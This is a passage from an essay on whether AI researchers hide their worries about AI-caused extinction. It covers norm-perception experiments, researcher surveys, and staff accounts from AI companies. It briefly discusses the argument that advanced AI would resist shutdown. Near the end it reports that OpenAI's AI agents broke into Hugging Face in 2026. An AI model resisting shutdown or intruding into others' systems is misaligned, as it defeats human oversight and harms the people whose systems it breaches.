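| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The differences in applications and interviews are statistically significant, but the difference in employment is not. Some husbands may also have exaggerated, particularly those who had learned that their neighbours would approve.

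Bursztyn and colleagues used a national online survey of about 1,500 married men to check whether the men had hidden their real views even on an anonymous form. Some respondents reported only how many statements on a list they supported, without saying which. Half of these lists included the statement about women working, so the difference in the average count between the two halves gave the level of support without revealing any individual's view. Support measured this way was 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly. In a separate survey, misperceptions were very large among men who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and very small among men who discussed it often. The mistake therefore seems to have come mostly from silence rather than lying, as in the laboratory where 60 worried staff never bring up the release.

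The researchers also worked with a Saudi survey company that offered about 300 women a one-day job. The women could telephone people from home or interview them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Hearing that 82% of young married men approved of women working outside the home raised the share choosing the mall job from 18% to about 33%. Without this information, some women apparently chose the lower-paid job because they underestimated how many men approved.

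This experiment is the closest of these to AI researchers' situation. The men knew many of the people whose disapproval they might have feared, the choice had consequences at home, and the effects lasted for months. But the treatment depends on most people holding a view whose popularity is underestimated, and this may not be true of related questions. In *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, students at King Saud University in Riyadh answered similar questions and also underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different on questions about how that work affects families. AI researchers might likewise misjudge their colleagues' views on extinction but accurately judge their views on regulation.

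A Saudi husband could also act alone, because his wife could apply for a job even if no other wife in the neighbourhood did. A researcher who wants to delay a release usually needs other people to object too. Correcting a belief about other people's opinions removes only one obstacle, and 68% of the men who saw the figures still took the gift card. Some probably had other reasons for taking it, since about two-thirds of the wives already had jobs, mostly at home.

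### How many people it takes to change a convention

A group can also change because some members refuse to go along with it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 online volunteers into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members paired off at random, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

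Where confederates made up less than 25% of a group, the old name survived, and an average of 6% of the ordinary members were using the new one by the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most ordinary members switched. In one case, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name caught on.

Volunteers could not see the whole group, so they judged from their recent partners which name was more likely to earn them money. Occasionally a volunteer met several confederates in quick succession and switched to the new name. When there were few confederates, her next partners mostly used the old name, so she switched back. With more confederates, volunteers who switched kept the new name for longer, and others met them and switched too. In a model where people remember their last 12 rounds, the new name spreads this way once the committed minority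 reaches about 24.3% of a large group. If people remember more rounds, the minority must be larger, but still well under half the group.

The 25% threshold might not apply to a real workplace, so 25 committed people might not be enough to change a laboratory of 100. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal figure, and earlier theories and case studies had suggested anything from 10% to 40%. Participants in the experiment also didn't care what the face was called, whereas people are attached to their real habits and opinions, which should make them harder to move. When the researchers added a bias towards the old name to their model, the minority required to change the name was only slightly larger, but they had to assume how strong the bias was.

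The experiment is more informative about how a worry becomes respectable than about how people come to believe it. Much like the name of a face in the experiment, whether a researcher can mention human extinction from AI in a conference paper without embarrassment depends largely on what others do. But whether AI could cause extinction is a question of fact, and the existence of a committed minority is not evidence about it.

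Unlike real dissenters, the confederates lost nothing by persisting. A quarter of a laboratory's staff might start out willing to object at every meeting, but if some give up or leave, the minority could fall below the tipping point before anyone else joins.

### What scientists lose by taking a side

Climate scientists have argued for years about whether advocacy damages their credibility. John Kotcher, who studied the question at George Mason University, had seen this worry as a communications officer for the National Academy of Sciences. He described "a lot of normative pressure" in science against anything resembling advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (2016).

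A national survey experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, published in 2017, tested whether scientists lose credibility when they advocate for policies. It showed more than 1,200 Americans Facebook posts by a fictional meteorologist, Dr David Wilson. The six versions ranged from a plain statement that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million to calls for specific policies, such as limiting emissions from coal plants. People rated Wilson about equally credible in every version except the one calling for more nuclear power plants, where he lost a little credibility. Their ratings of the scientific community hardly changed. People may have been reacting to that policy and not to advocacy in general. An AI researcher who calls for outside testing of new models might get a different reception from one who calls for a ban on training them.

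A Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the findings but said that scientists should not take them as "a green light" to speak without considering the repercussions. Later experiments have tested protest and arrest.

In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) had 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil and gas drilling. The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed it, in others he took part, and in the rest no scientist appeared. Taking part did not lower the credibility of the scientist or of environmental scientists generally. But a scientist's involvement also did not reduce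 support for drilling or increase support for the activists, which gives some support to people who don't protest because they think it is futile.

Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, found a downside to such activism. In their first experiment, 491 Americans each read about two climate scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public lectures and talked to the media. In the second, 636 Americans compared a scientist who taught and did research with one police had arrested for helping to block a railway.

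| Average rating | Scientist who was not an activist | Activist scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, rallies and letters (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.44 |
| Expertise, arrest at a blockade (1 to 7) | 6.24 | 5.42 |
| Credibility of findings, arrest at a blockade (0 to 10) | 8.15 | 6.71 |
| Trust in the scientist's field, arrest at a blockade (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 5.13 |

Rallies and letters caused only a small loss, and readers agreed with the activist's message about as much as with the other scientist's. The arrest caused a loss several times larger, which extended to the scientist's field. That gives colleagues a selfish reason to discourage a protester, similar to the senior AI researchers' worry that work on malevolent AI would harm their funding.

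The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who endorsed it, so both had already taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist with a scientist who had not taken a side. Most of the damage to a scientist's reputation may come from taking a side publicly at all. Thürmer and colleagues also showed each person both scientists, one after the other, and this direct comparison probably made the difference look larger than it would in ordinary life. Their findings about damage to the wider field are harder to reconcile with those of Dablander and colleagues.

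The arrest's effect also depended on the audience. It lowered the credibility of the scientist's findings from 7.79 to 5.98 out of 10 among readers who did not consider themselves activists, but only from 8.88 to 8.10 among those who did. Left-leaning readers and those who trusted science also reacted less strongly. Similarly, a worried AI researcher might lose little by speaking up at a company where colleagues share the worry, and more at a laboratory where they treat the subject as a joke.

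All these experiments measured the opinions of the general public, who do not hire scientists or review their grants. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with other scientists, the people able to judge whether research is sound. A scientist can lose credibility with other scientists while keeping it with the public. Patenaude and Bloomfield (2022), in *Topical Analysis of Nuclear Experts' Perceptions*, describe the "Sagan effect", named after the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan, in which some scientists fear that their colleagues will think them less competent the more often they appear in public.

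A better test for AI would ask members of hiring committees to rate applications that differ only in whether the candidate has publicly warned about extinction. If they gave lower ratings to candidates who had, the fear of being penalised for speaking up would be well founded. If they didn't, the fear would be mistaken but could still keep people quiet, just as Saudi husbands held back because they expected disapproval that most of their neighbours did not feel.

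## Surveys and interviews: what AI researchers believe and what they say

If AI researchers are hiding a fear of extinction from one another, it should show up in confidential surveys. In one large survey, about half of researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In a larger one, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The same people could honestly have given both answers, since someone can think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about another risk.

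### A 5% chance of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The team invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk, and the team paid participants.

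Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or time period they specified.

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
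| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of their paper (October 2025) that 68% of respondents nevertheless thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

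Worried people may have been more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey, Grace replies that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5%, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. So campaigners probably did not produce the result. It is harder to rule out that people who find such questions pointless ignored the invitation.

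How researchers recruit people can greatly affect the answers they get. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the first question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Those people had chosen to attend an event about existential risk. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%.

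The 5% figure is also old, since it comes from the first year after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts wrote in October 2025 that the results of its 2024 survey were coming soon.

### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors, inviting them to take an unpaid survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 completed surveys, about 4% of the number invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 free-text answers, which the team sorted by hand into 51 categories.

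Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, less than hype (5.1%).

The figure for existential risk is low, at 3%, partly because of how the team divided the answers. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives about 10%, close to the largest single category, though some answers may be in more than one. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Still, some of those people may have had ordinary failures in mind. Merging the categories for misuse and careless use would also produce a bigger group, with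 nearly 25% of answers.

The surveys conflict mostly because their questions differ. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and is almost certain that it will flood the next election with lies. She will say 5% if asked for the probability of extinction, but may well say misinformation if asked what worries her most. In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme", more than for any other scenario. AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful came tenth in the ranking by extreme concern alone.

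The two teams criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts points to the London survey's lower response rate and notes that the London team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Both criticisms are fair, but neither explains much of the difference between 3% and 50%. The AI Impacts result doesn't show that researchers are frightened, and the London result doesn't show that they think extinction is very unlikely, because the London team never asked them how likely it was.

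Yet 5% is high for a risk of this kind. Few people would board a plane they thought had a 5% chance of crashing. Either many researchers have an alarming belief that has little effect on what they do, or they don't mean by 5% what a passenger would.

### How much the wording matters

Answers to two of AI Impacts' questions are inconsistent, which is one reason to distrust the exact numbers. Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But the median answer to the question about control was twice as high, as it was in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The word "control" probably brought a particular story to mind, which is easier to believe than an abstract possibility.

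*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a more extreme example from a 2023 study by the same institute. The participants were college graduates, not AI experts. Those who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the researchers asked for odds of one in some number, and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI researchers use probabilities at work, so they are probably less easily swayed by how a question is asked, but few of them have practice estimating the odds of an event that has never happened.

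Survey results also depend on which outcome people are asked about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%. Superforecasters therefore expect an AI disaster, but they also think AI will almost certainly not wipe us out, and a journalist could truthfully report either view.

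For some researchers the 5% is a considered judgment, but for others it may be a polite way of saying "I can't rule it out" when the survey requires a number. So we should not read it as a secret that researchers keep from each other.

### The case for sincere disagreement

Many researchers don't warn about extinction because they don't expect it. In the 2023 survey, where respondents faced no penalty for answering honestly, 42% gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. We don't need social pressure to explain why they are silent in public.

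One source of disagreement is distrust of abstract argument. The usual argument that AI could cause extinction concerns systems that nobody has built yet. One claim, for example, is that a sufficiently capable machine would resist being switched off whatever its goal, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. Engineers often see plausible ideas fail when built, and they have learned to trust experiments more than chains of reasoning. One expert surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) complained that a reading extrapolated naively from a graph. The expert wrote that, by the same logic, Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the Planck length, the smallest distance with a clear meaning in physics.

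This attitude has served engineers well, and AI has a long record of failed predictions. The main objection is that the decisive experiment might be the catastrophe itself. A sceptic can answer that weaker systems should show warning signs first, and that she will change her mind when they do. The professors who began confiding in Krueger as the models improved in 2021 and 2022 may have changed their minds in this way.

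Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022, recorded what people say when someone puts the arguments to them directly. Nearly all of the interviewees had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether they would have an incentive to avoid being shut down. About six in ten of those who answered accepted each argument at some point in the conversation. Many people also raised objections:

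- Developers will solve these problems in the normal course of building AI.
- They will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
- They will not give a system the kind of objective that leads to the problem.
- People, or other AI systems, will supervise it.
- Humans do not share one another's goals perfectly either, and society copes.

Advocates of AI safety dispute each of these reasons, but they are the kind of reasons we would expect from sincere disagreement. The counts are rough because one person labelled most of the transcripts and Gates did not ask everyone every question.

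Other researchers accept that the risk exists but think present harms matter more. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees said they were more concerned about people misusing AI, and eleven thought advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Misinformation and biased software hurt people now, and a researcher can measure the harm and see whether her work reduces it. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey read Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

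Gates also asked 55 people whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Most of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The others commonly said that they had different priorities and skills, that it was not their problem, or that they would need to see examples in current systems. Fear of what colleagues would think was not among the main reasons. This is some evidence against the idea that such fear keeps people from working on alignment, although they may not admit to it or even notice it.

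Some disbelief could instead come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 answered. He asked how well they knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name.

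Field's data give only modest support to his conclusion that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and may have chosen their jobs because they were already worried. Many respondents also accepted the idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

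If unfamiliarity were the main cause, explaining the arguments should change minds. Field gave each respondent one of four short articles, including one by Russell, and found no significant effect. Gates had more success. Five or six months after the interviews, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The conversations may have worked better because people could raise their own objections, but the interviewees may also have been polite to the people who had interviewed them.

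Sincere disagreement is often milder than public arguments suggest. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone who holds both views might be glad that somebody works on the problem and still decline to sign a letter about it, even if they don't fear how others would react.

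### Steady estimates, louder warnings

The surveys also allow a comparison of private opinion with public talk over time. The median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI a 5% chance in 2016, 2022 and 2023, though a separate survey in 2019 put the median at 2%. Public talk changed over the same period. Critch and Krueger noted in 2020 that technical papers left out extinction, but in 2023 prominent scientists warned about it in a public statement. The mean estimate even fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

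We would expect this pattern if speaking out had become less socially risky while beliefs stayed the same, but some beliefs did change. Researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner, which makes a 5% risk more pressing. Between 2022 and 2023, their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority also rose, from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. And the few people who speak out may have changed their minds even though the median researcher did not.

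Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought extremely bad outcomes were. So if professors warn about extinction more often than their students do, it is probably not because they are more worried. Job security could explain such a difference, but so could journalists' preference for quoting professors.

Private answers also offer a weak test of whether financial interest affects what researchers believe. Karanam reports that the share of researchers naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. If high salaries led people to talk themselves out of the worry, we would expect a lower share in industry. Money could still keep industry researchers from saying publicly what they report privately.

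### What organisations told the European Commission

A better comparison would use private and public statements by the same people. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tried something close to this with responses to the European Commission's 2020 and 2021 consultations on AI regulation. Of 857 submissions, 348 contained both free text and ratings from 0 to 5 of how concerned the respondent was about safety, how concerned they were about rights, and how important they thought it was to make AI explainable. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina had a language model score the texts on the same three topics, then subtracted each respondent's standardised ratings from their standardised text scores.

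Business associations had the largest gap, at +1.0, meaning they emphasised these concerns more in their texts than in their ratings, compared with other respondents. Public authorities had a gap of −0.7. The 48 academics had a gap of −0.2, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina warn against treating the gap between business associations' text scores and their own ratings as evidence of strategy. The language model gave almost identical scores each time it read the same texts, but its scores for safety had practically no correlation with respondents' ratings (0.03). It scored whether a text discussed safety risks, whereas the ratings measured how concerned the respondent was. A trade association could get a high text score and a low rating by writing three pages on safety to argue that existing law already deals with it. Business associations might still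 exaggerate their concern because they want regulators to see them as responsible. That would be the opposite of a researcher who plays down a worry at a conference, and would fit the idea that social rewards depend on the audience.

The ratings came from the same public website as the texts, so they were not private either, and respondents may have chosen them with the Commission in mind. Most respondents in the larger groups were answering for organisations, and the questions covered safety in general rather than extinction. The study therefore gives no good evidence that academics hide their concerns about AI, but it could easily have missed this if they did.

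### The missing study

We can't tell from these results whether AI researchers know what their colleagues think. Surveyors can detect pluralistic ignorance only if they ask people for both their own view and their guess about everyone else's, as the experimenters did with the husbands in Riyadh.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". The question covered only timing, and the answers don't show whether respondents thought their colleagues expected such machines sooner or later than they did.

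In response to a more suggestive question in the same survey, about how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". A researcher who worries about extinction could reasonably expect many colleagues to think she has misunderstood something. Yet the typical respondent gave extinction a 5% chance. Respondents may have had the general public in mind, though, and might be more charitable to a colleague.

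The closest thing to the missing study is a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. Of these, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents also predicted how others would answer questions about controversies in the field, and they were often wrong. For example, they greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that simply scaling up existing methods would solve real-world problems. So researchers can misjudge opinion in their own field, even on subjects they discuss at work.

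A new study could ask AI researchers to estimate the chance of extinction, then offer a prize for the best guess of the median answer. Both questions should use the same wording, because a small difference could create a larger gap between the actual and guessed medians than any real misunderstanding would. The study could also ask whether researchers would give the same answer on a conference panel, and how many colleagues they think would respect them less for it, because a researcher may know that colleagues share her worry but still expect them to disapprove of her for voicing it.

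Researchers could also misjudge how worried their colleagues are about AI risk, in either direction. In 2016, a worried researcher might have underestimated how many colleagues agreed with her. After years of public warnings from famous scientists, researchers may now overestimate their colleagues' concern.

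## Personal accounts and dismissals: what speaking has cost

Researchers who wonder whether colleagues would think less of them for talking about extinction can look at a handful of first-hand accounts from people who did, one dispute over contracts and several dismissals. Most of the formal cases come from OpenAI.

In June 2022, an online discussion took up the question of why worry about advanced AI had spread so slowly through machine learning. One participant, who had worked at an AI laboratory owned by one of the largest technology companies, described trying to talk to colleagues there about large-scale risks. Raising the subject was a faux pas, even over lunch. It was distracting, because a deep question could take up an afternoon, and rude, because it implied that work everyone cared about might be harmful. It also made the speaker look low status, because colleagues associated the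 subject with an internet subculture whose politics they disliked.

Looking low status and seeming rude are both social costs. But a colleague who changes the subject may just have a paper to finish, and the person who raised it may not be able to tell this from disapproval. The participant was also guessing at what colleagues thought, and admitted that the group's work had little to do with human-level AI.

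The same person argued that most engineers take their moral cues from social feedback and rarely from arguments. That month, prominent researchers had signed an open letter condemning Yannic Kilcher. He had trained a language model on millions of threads from a forum full of racist abuse and let it post there more than 30,000 times without revealing that it was a bot. The letter had an impressive list of signatures within a day, so the field could punish irresponsible work quickly when its members recognised the harm. But anyone could read Kilcher's posts, whereas harm from an uncontrollable AI was a forecast. A researcher who cares more about visible harm could sign that letter and ignore talk of extinction without fearing anyone's disapproval.

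Others in the discussion had different explanations. One thought the usual arguments for the risk were not very strong, and that worried people overrated them because the unconvinced had lost interest and left. Another, like Krueger, blamed the field's past cycles of hype and disappointment, which had made any talk of human-level AI embarrassing. The participant who described the lunches also had a proposal for winning engineers over, but did not share it, citing a lack of "social capital" on that forum, which suggests that worried people can be afraid of one another too.

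Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, noticed a different effect. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), he writes that extinction sounds so much like dystopian science fiction that many "entirely reasonable researchers" he talks to also dismiss risks that sound nothing like it. His examples include automated phishing, mass surveillance and mass unemployment. If he is right, the low standing of extinction risk makes other risks less respectable too, which gives someone who cares mostly about surveillance a reason to keep her distance from people who talk about extinction.

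Carlini doesn't report losing anything by speaking, and his history is a good example of sincere disagreement. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model. Carlini went as Google's representative because he thought OpenAI's caution was unreasonable and wanted to argue against it. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2 for the wrong reason, since it was harmless only because it was incompetent. He changed his mind because later models improved.

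### Whether to say it in public

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks worried people bring some of the disapproval on themselves. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that listeners are very good at picking up shame. If a speaker seems embarrassed to believe that AI could kill everyone, listeners treat the belief as embarrassing. They are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker talks about it as a serious and widely shared concern. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

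Soares's other evidence comes from the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. He also reports that few of the famous strangers they emailed replied, and that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it in public.

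That last detail looks like preference falsification, although the politician may have been flattering the author in private rather than hiding a view from voters. Soares was also promoting a book. None of this tests the claim about shame, because nobody compared the same message delivered with and without embarrassment.

A friend of Soares helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares advised making the bill much more explicit about the risk of extinction. After the governor vetoed it, the friend concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians had treated such rules as red tape for an ordinary industry, but he admits that the veto fits both views. One reader agreed with him about shame but still thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious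 when the listener doesn't find it obvious, because the listener may feel that the speaker thinks she is an idiot or that she has no room to object.

Later in 2025, Bagiński and Buteau applied a similar argument to staff at AI companies. They wrote that many people who join these companies to work on safety think in private that the race to build advanced AI is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. They argued that these people should say so publicly. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he would not, and he and Soares argued about it at length.

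Nanda's first reason was that he disagreed. He did not think a ban was politically achievable or that governments would carry it out well, and he did not think making AI safe was so hard that every current plan was doomed. He asked critics to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before concluding that company staff were corrupt.

He also doubted that speaking would help, because a public statement would either go unnoticed and achieve nothing or attract attention and reduce his influence inside the company. He feared that senior managers would come to see all safety researchers as radical troublemakers, and then listen to them less when deciding how to build and release models. Dismissal didn't worry him much. The reaction he feared would damage the standing of colleagues as well as the speaker, much as the arrested climate scientist in the experiment by Thürmer and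 colleagues lowered trust in the whole field.

Soares answered that policymakers are unsure whether the danger is real and look to the companies for a signal. If staff who privately want everyone to stop talk only about their technical work, listeners conclude that the scientists have things under control. He saw a large difference between a company scientist who says there is a lot of risk and one who begs the world to shut down every AI company, including her own. He had heard that elected officials notice when nobody makes that plea. He expects officials who understand the situation to make better decisions of other kinds too, so his argument does not depend on a ban being achievable.

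They disagreed most about how much a few people speaking out would matter. Nanda pointed out that famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had already raised the alarm, and said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, could agree on such a statement. Soares thought that 12 respected people inside one company would be enough to change what their colleagues felt able to say, but neither man had data on how many it would take.

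Nanda and Soares agreed on more than their tone suggested. Nanda proposed writing internal memos and sharing frightening examples of AI behaviour in popular company channels, where an employee can be blunt without creating a publicity problem. Soares accepted that for a little-known researcher this was probably better than speaking publicly. Nanda accepted that interviews are difficult. He said a company's communications staff often insist on editing podcasts, and an employee who says something inflammatory stops getting permission to appear. So he chooses his words carefully and avoids some topics, and he knows that someone who takes his interviews as his full opinion may draw wrong conclusions.

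Nanda thought this was how any large, cautious company behaves, and that the public should take it into account. Soares thought AI was a special case, because companies point to their safety research to justify continuing. If a researcher lost permission to discuss her work merely for mentioning she would prefer everyone to stop, he thought she should consider leaving and giving that as the reason.

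In his replies, Nanda expresses sincere disagreement, a sense of futility and fear of losing influence, and he seems to mean all three. Someone who knew only that he had not called for a ban could not have guessed this mixture. He is also fairly open about his position, since he argued against a ban under his own name.

### What other staff reported

Other employees joined the argument. One who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and thought, with about 70% confidence, that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. This employee regularly said such things inside the company and did not find it particularly harmful to them, but did not expect the same elsewhere. They also said they would probably quit if large fractions of staff at rival companies felt similarly. This is a threshold of the kind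 Granovetter described, except that the people who have to move first work for competitors, and the employee can't easily see what they think.

The Anthropic employee's account conflicts with Nanda's less than it appears to. The employee was describing blunt talk inside the company, which Nanda also thought fairly safe, whereas Nanda was worried about public statements. Anthropic's leaders also warn publicly about the dangers of AI, so an employee who does the same stands out less there. Someone who suffered for such talk might have stopped, or left, and would not have been in the discussion to report it.

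A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind gave the clearest description of fear. They felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking in public while at OpenAI, and a weaker version of it at DeepMind. In hindsight, there was often nothing specific to be afraid of. At one point they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but still feared angering people enough to be fired. Financial interest doesn't explain this fear well, because someone who hardly cares about leaving a job should not be much afraid of losing it. The former employee came to think that almost everyone who worries about a company's image is watching what everyone else worries about, and that few act on their own beliefs.

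If fears like this are common, people may stay silent even when no manager has threatened them. They would also be slow to discover that they were mistaken, since they could only test the fear by speaking.

Not everyone was hiding alarm. Someone who worked on OpenAI's models and felt good about accelerating them thought the danger from superintelligence was well worth worrying about, but that the chance of disaster in the next few decades was tiny. Another participant opposed a pause but defended a colleague's right to call for coordination against racing. A third was unsure about timing, and suspected that a pause would be more useful later, when there was better evidence of AI systems misbehaving and AI could help with the research. One participant warned that if calling for a ban became the norm among safety researchers, colleagues would pressure people to make stronger statements than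 they believed.

In 2026 Nanda's guess about numbers began to look low. In July, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face, over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, a milder request than the one Nanda had in mind. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the break-in also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher whose warnings caught lawmakers' attention. Soares had predicted that public resignations would make news. But the attack was frightening enough that it could have drawn lawmakers' attention by itself, and it may have changed employees' minds as well as made it safer for them to speak.

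### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, the best-documented penalty for criticising an AI company was financial. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in its governance division, refused, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company backed down after press coverage in May 2024.

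Contractual threats don't weaken as more people defy them. But OpenAI backed down once the terms became public, presumably because they made the company look bad, which is itself a social cost.

Kokotajlo's choice shows that the penalty was large and that at least one person was willing to accept it, but not how many others signed and then kept quiet about something they wanted to say. Some who signed may have had no complaint, so they kept the money without giving anything up.

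In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, they said, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. It also had an anonymous hotline for staff to raise concerns.

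Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how few details the signatories gave. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have known more than their agreements allowed them to reveal, or they may have had little to reveal beyond a general worry about where the company was going. A confidentiality agreement prevents outsiders from telling the difference, and this hurts honest critics as well as the public.

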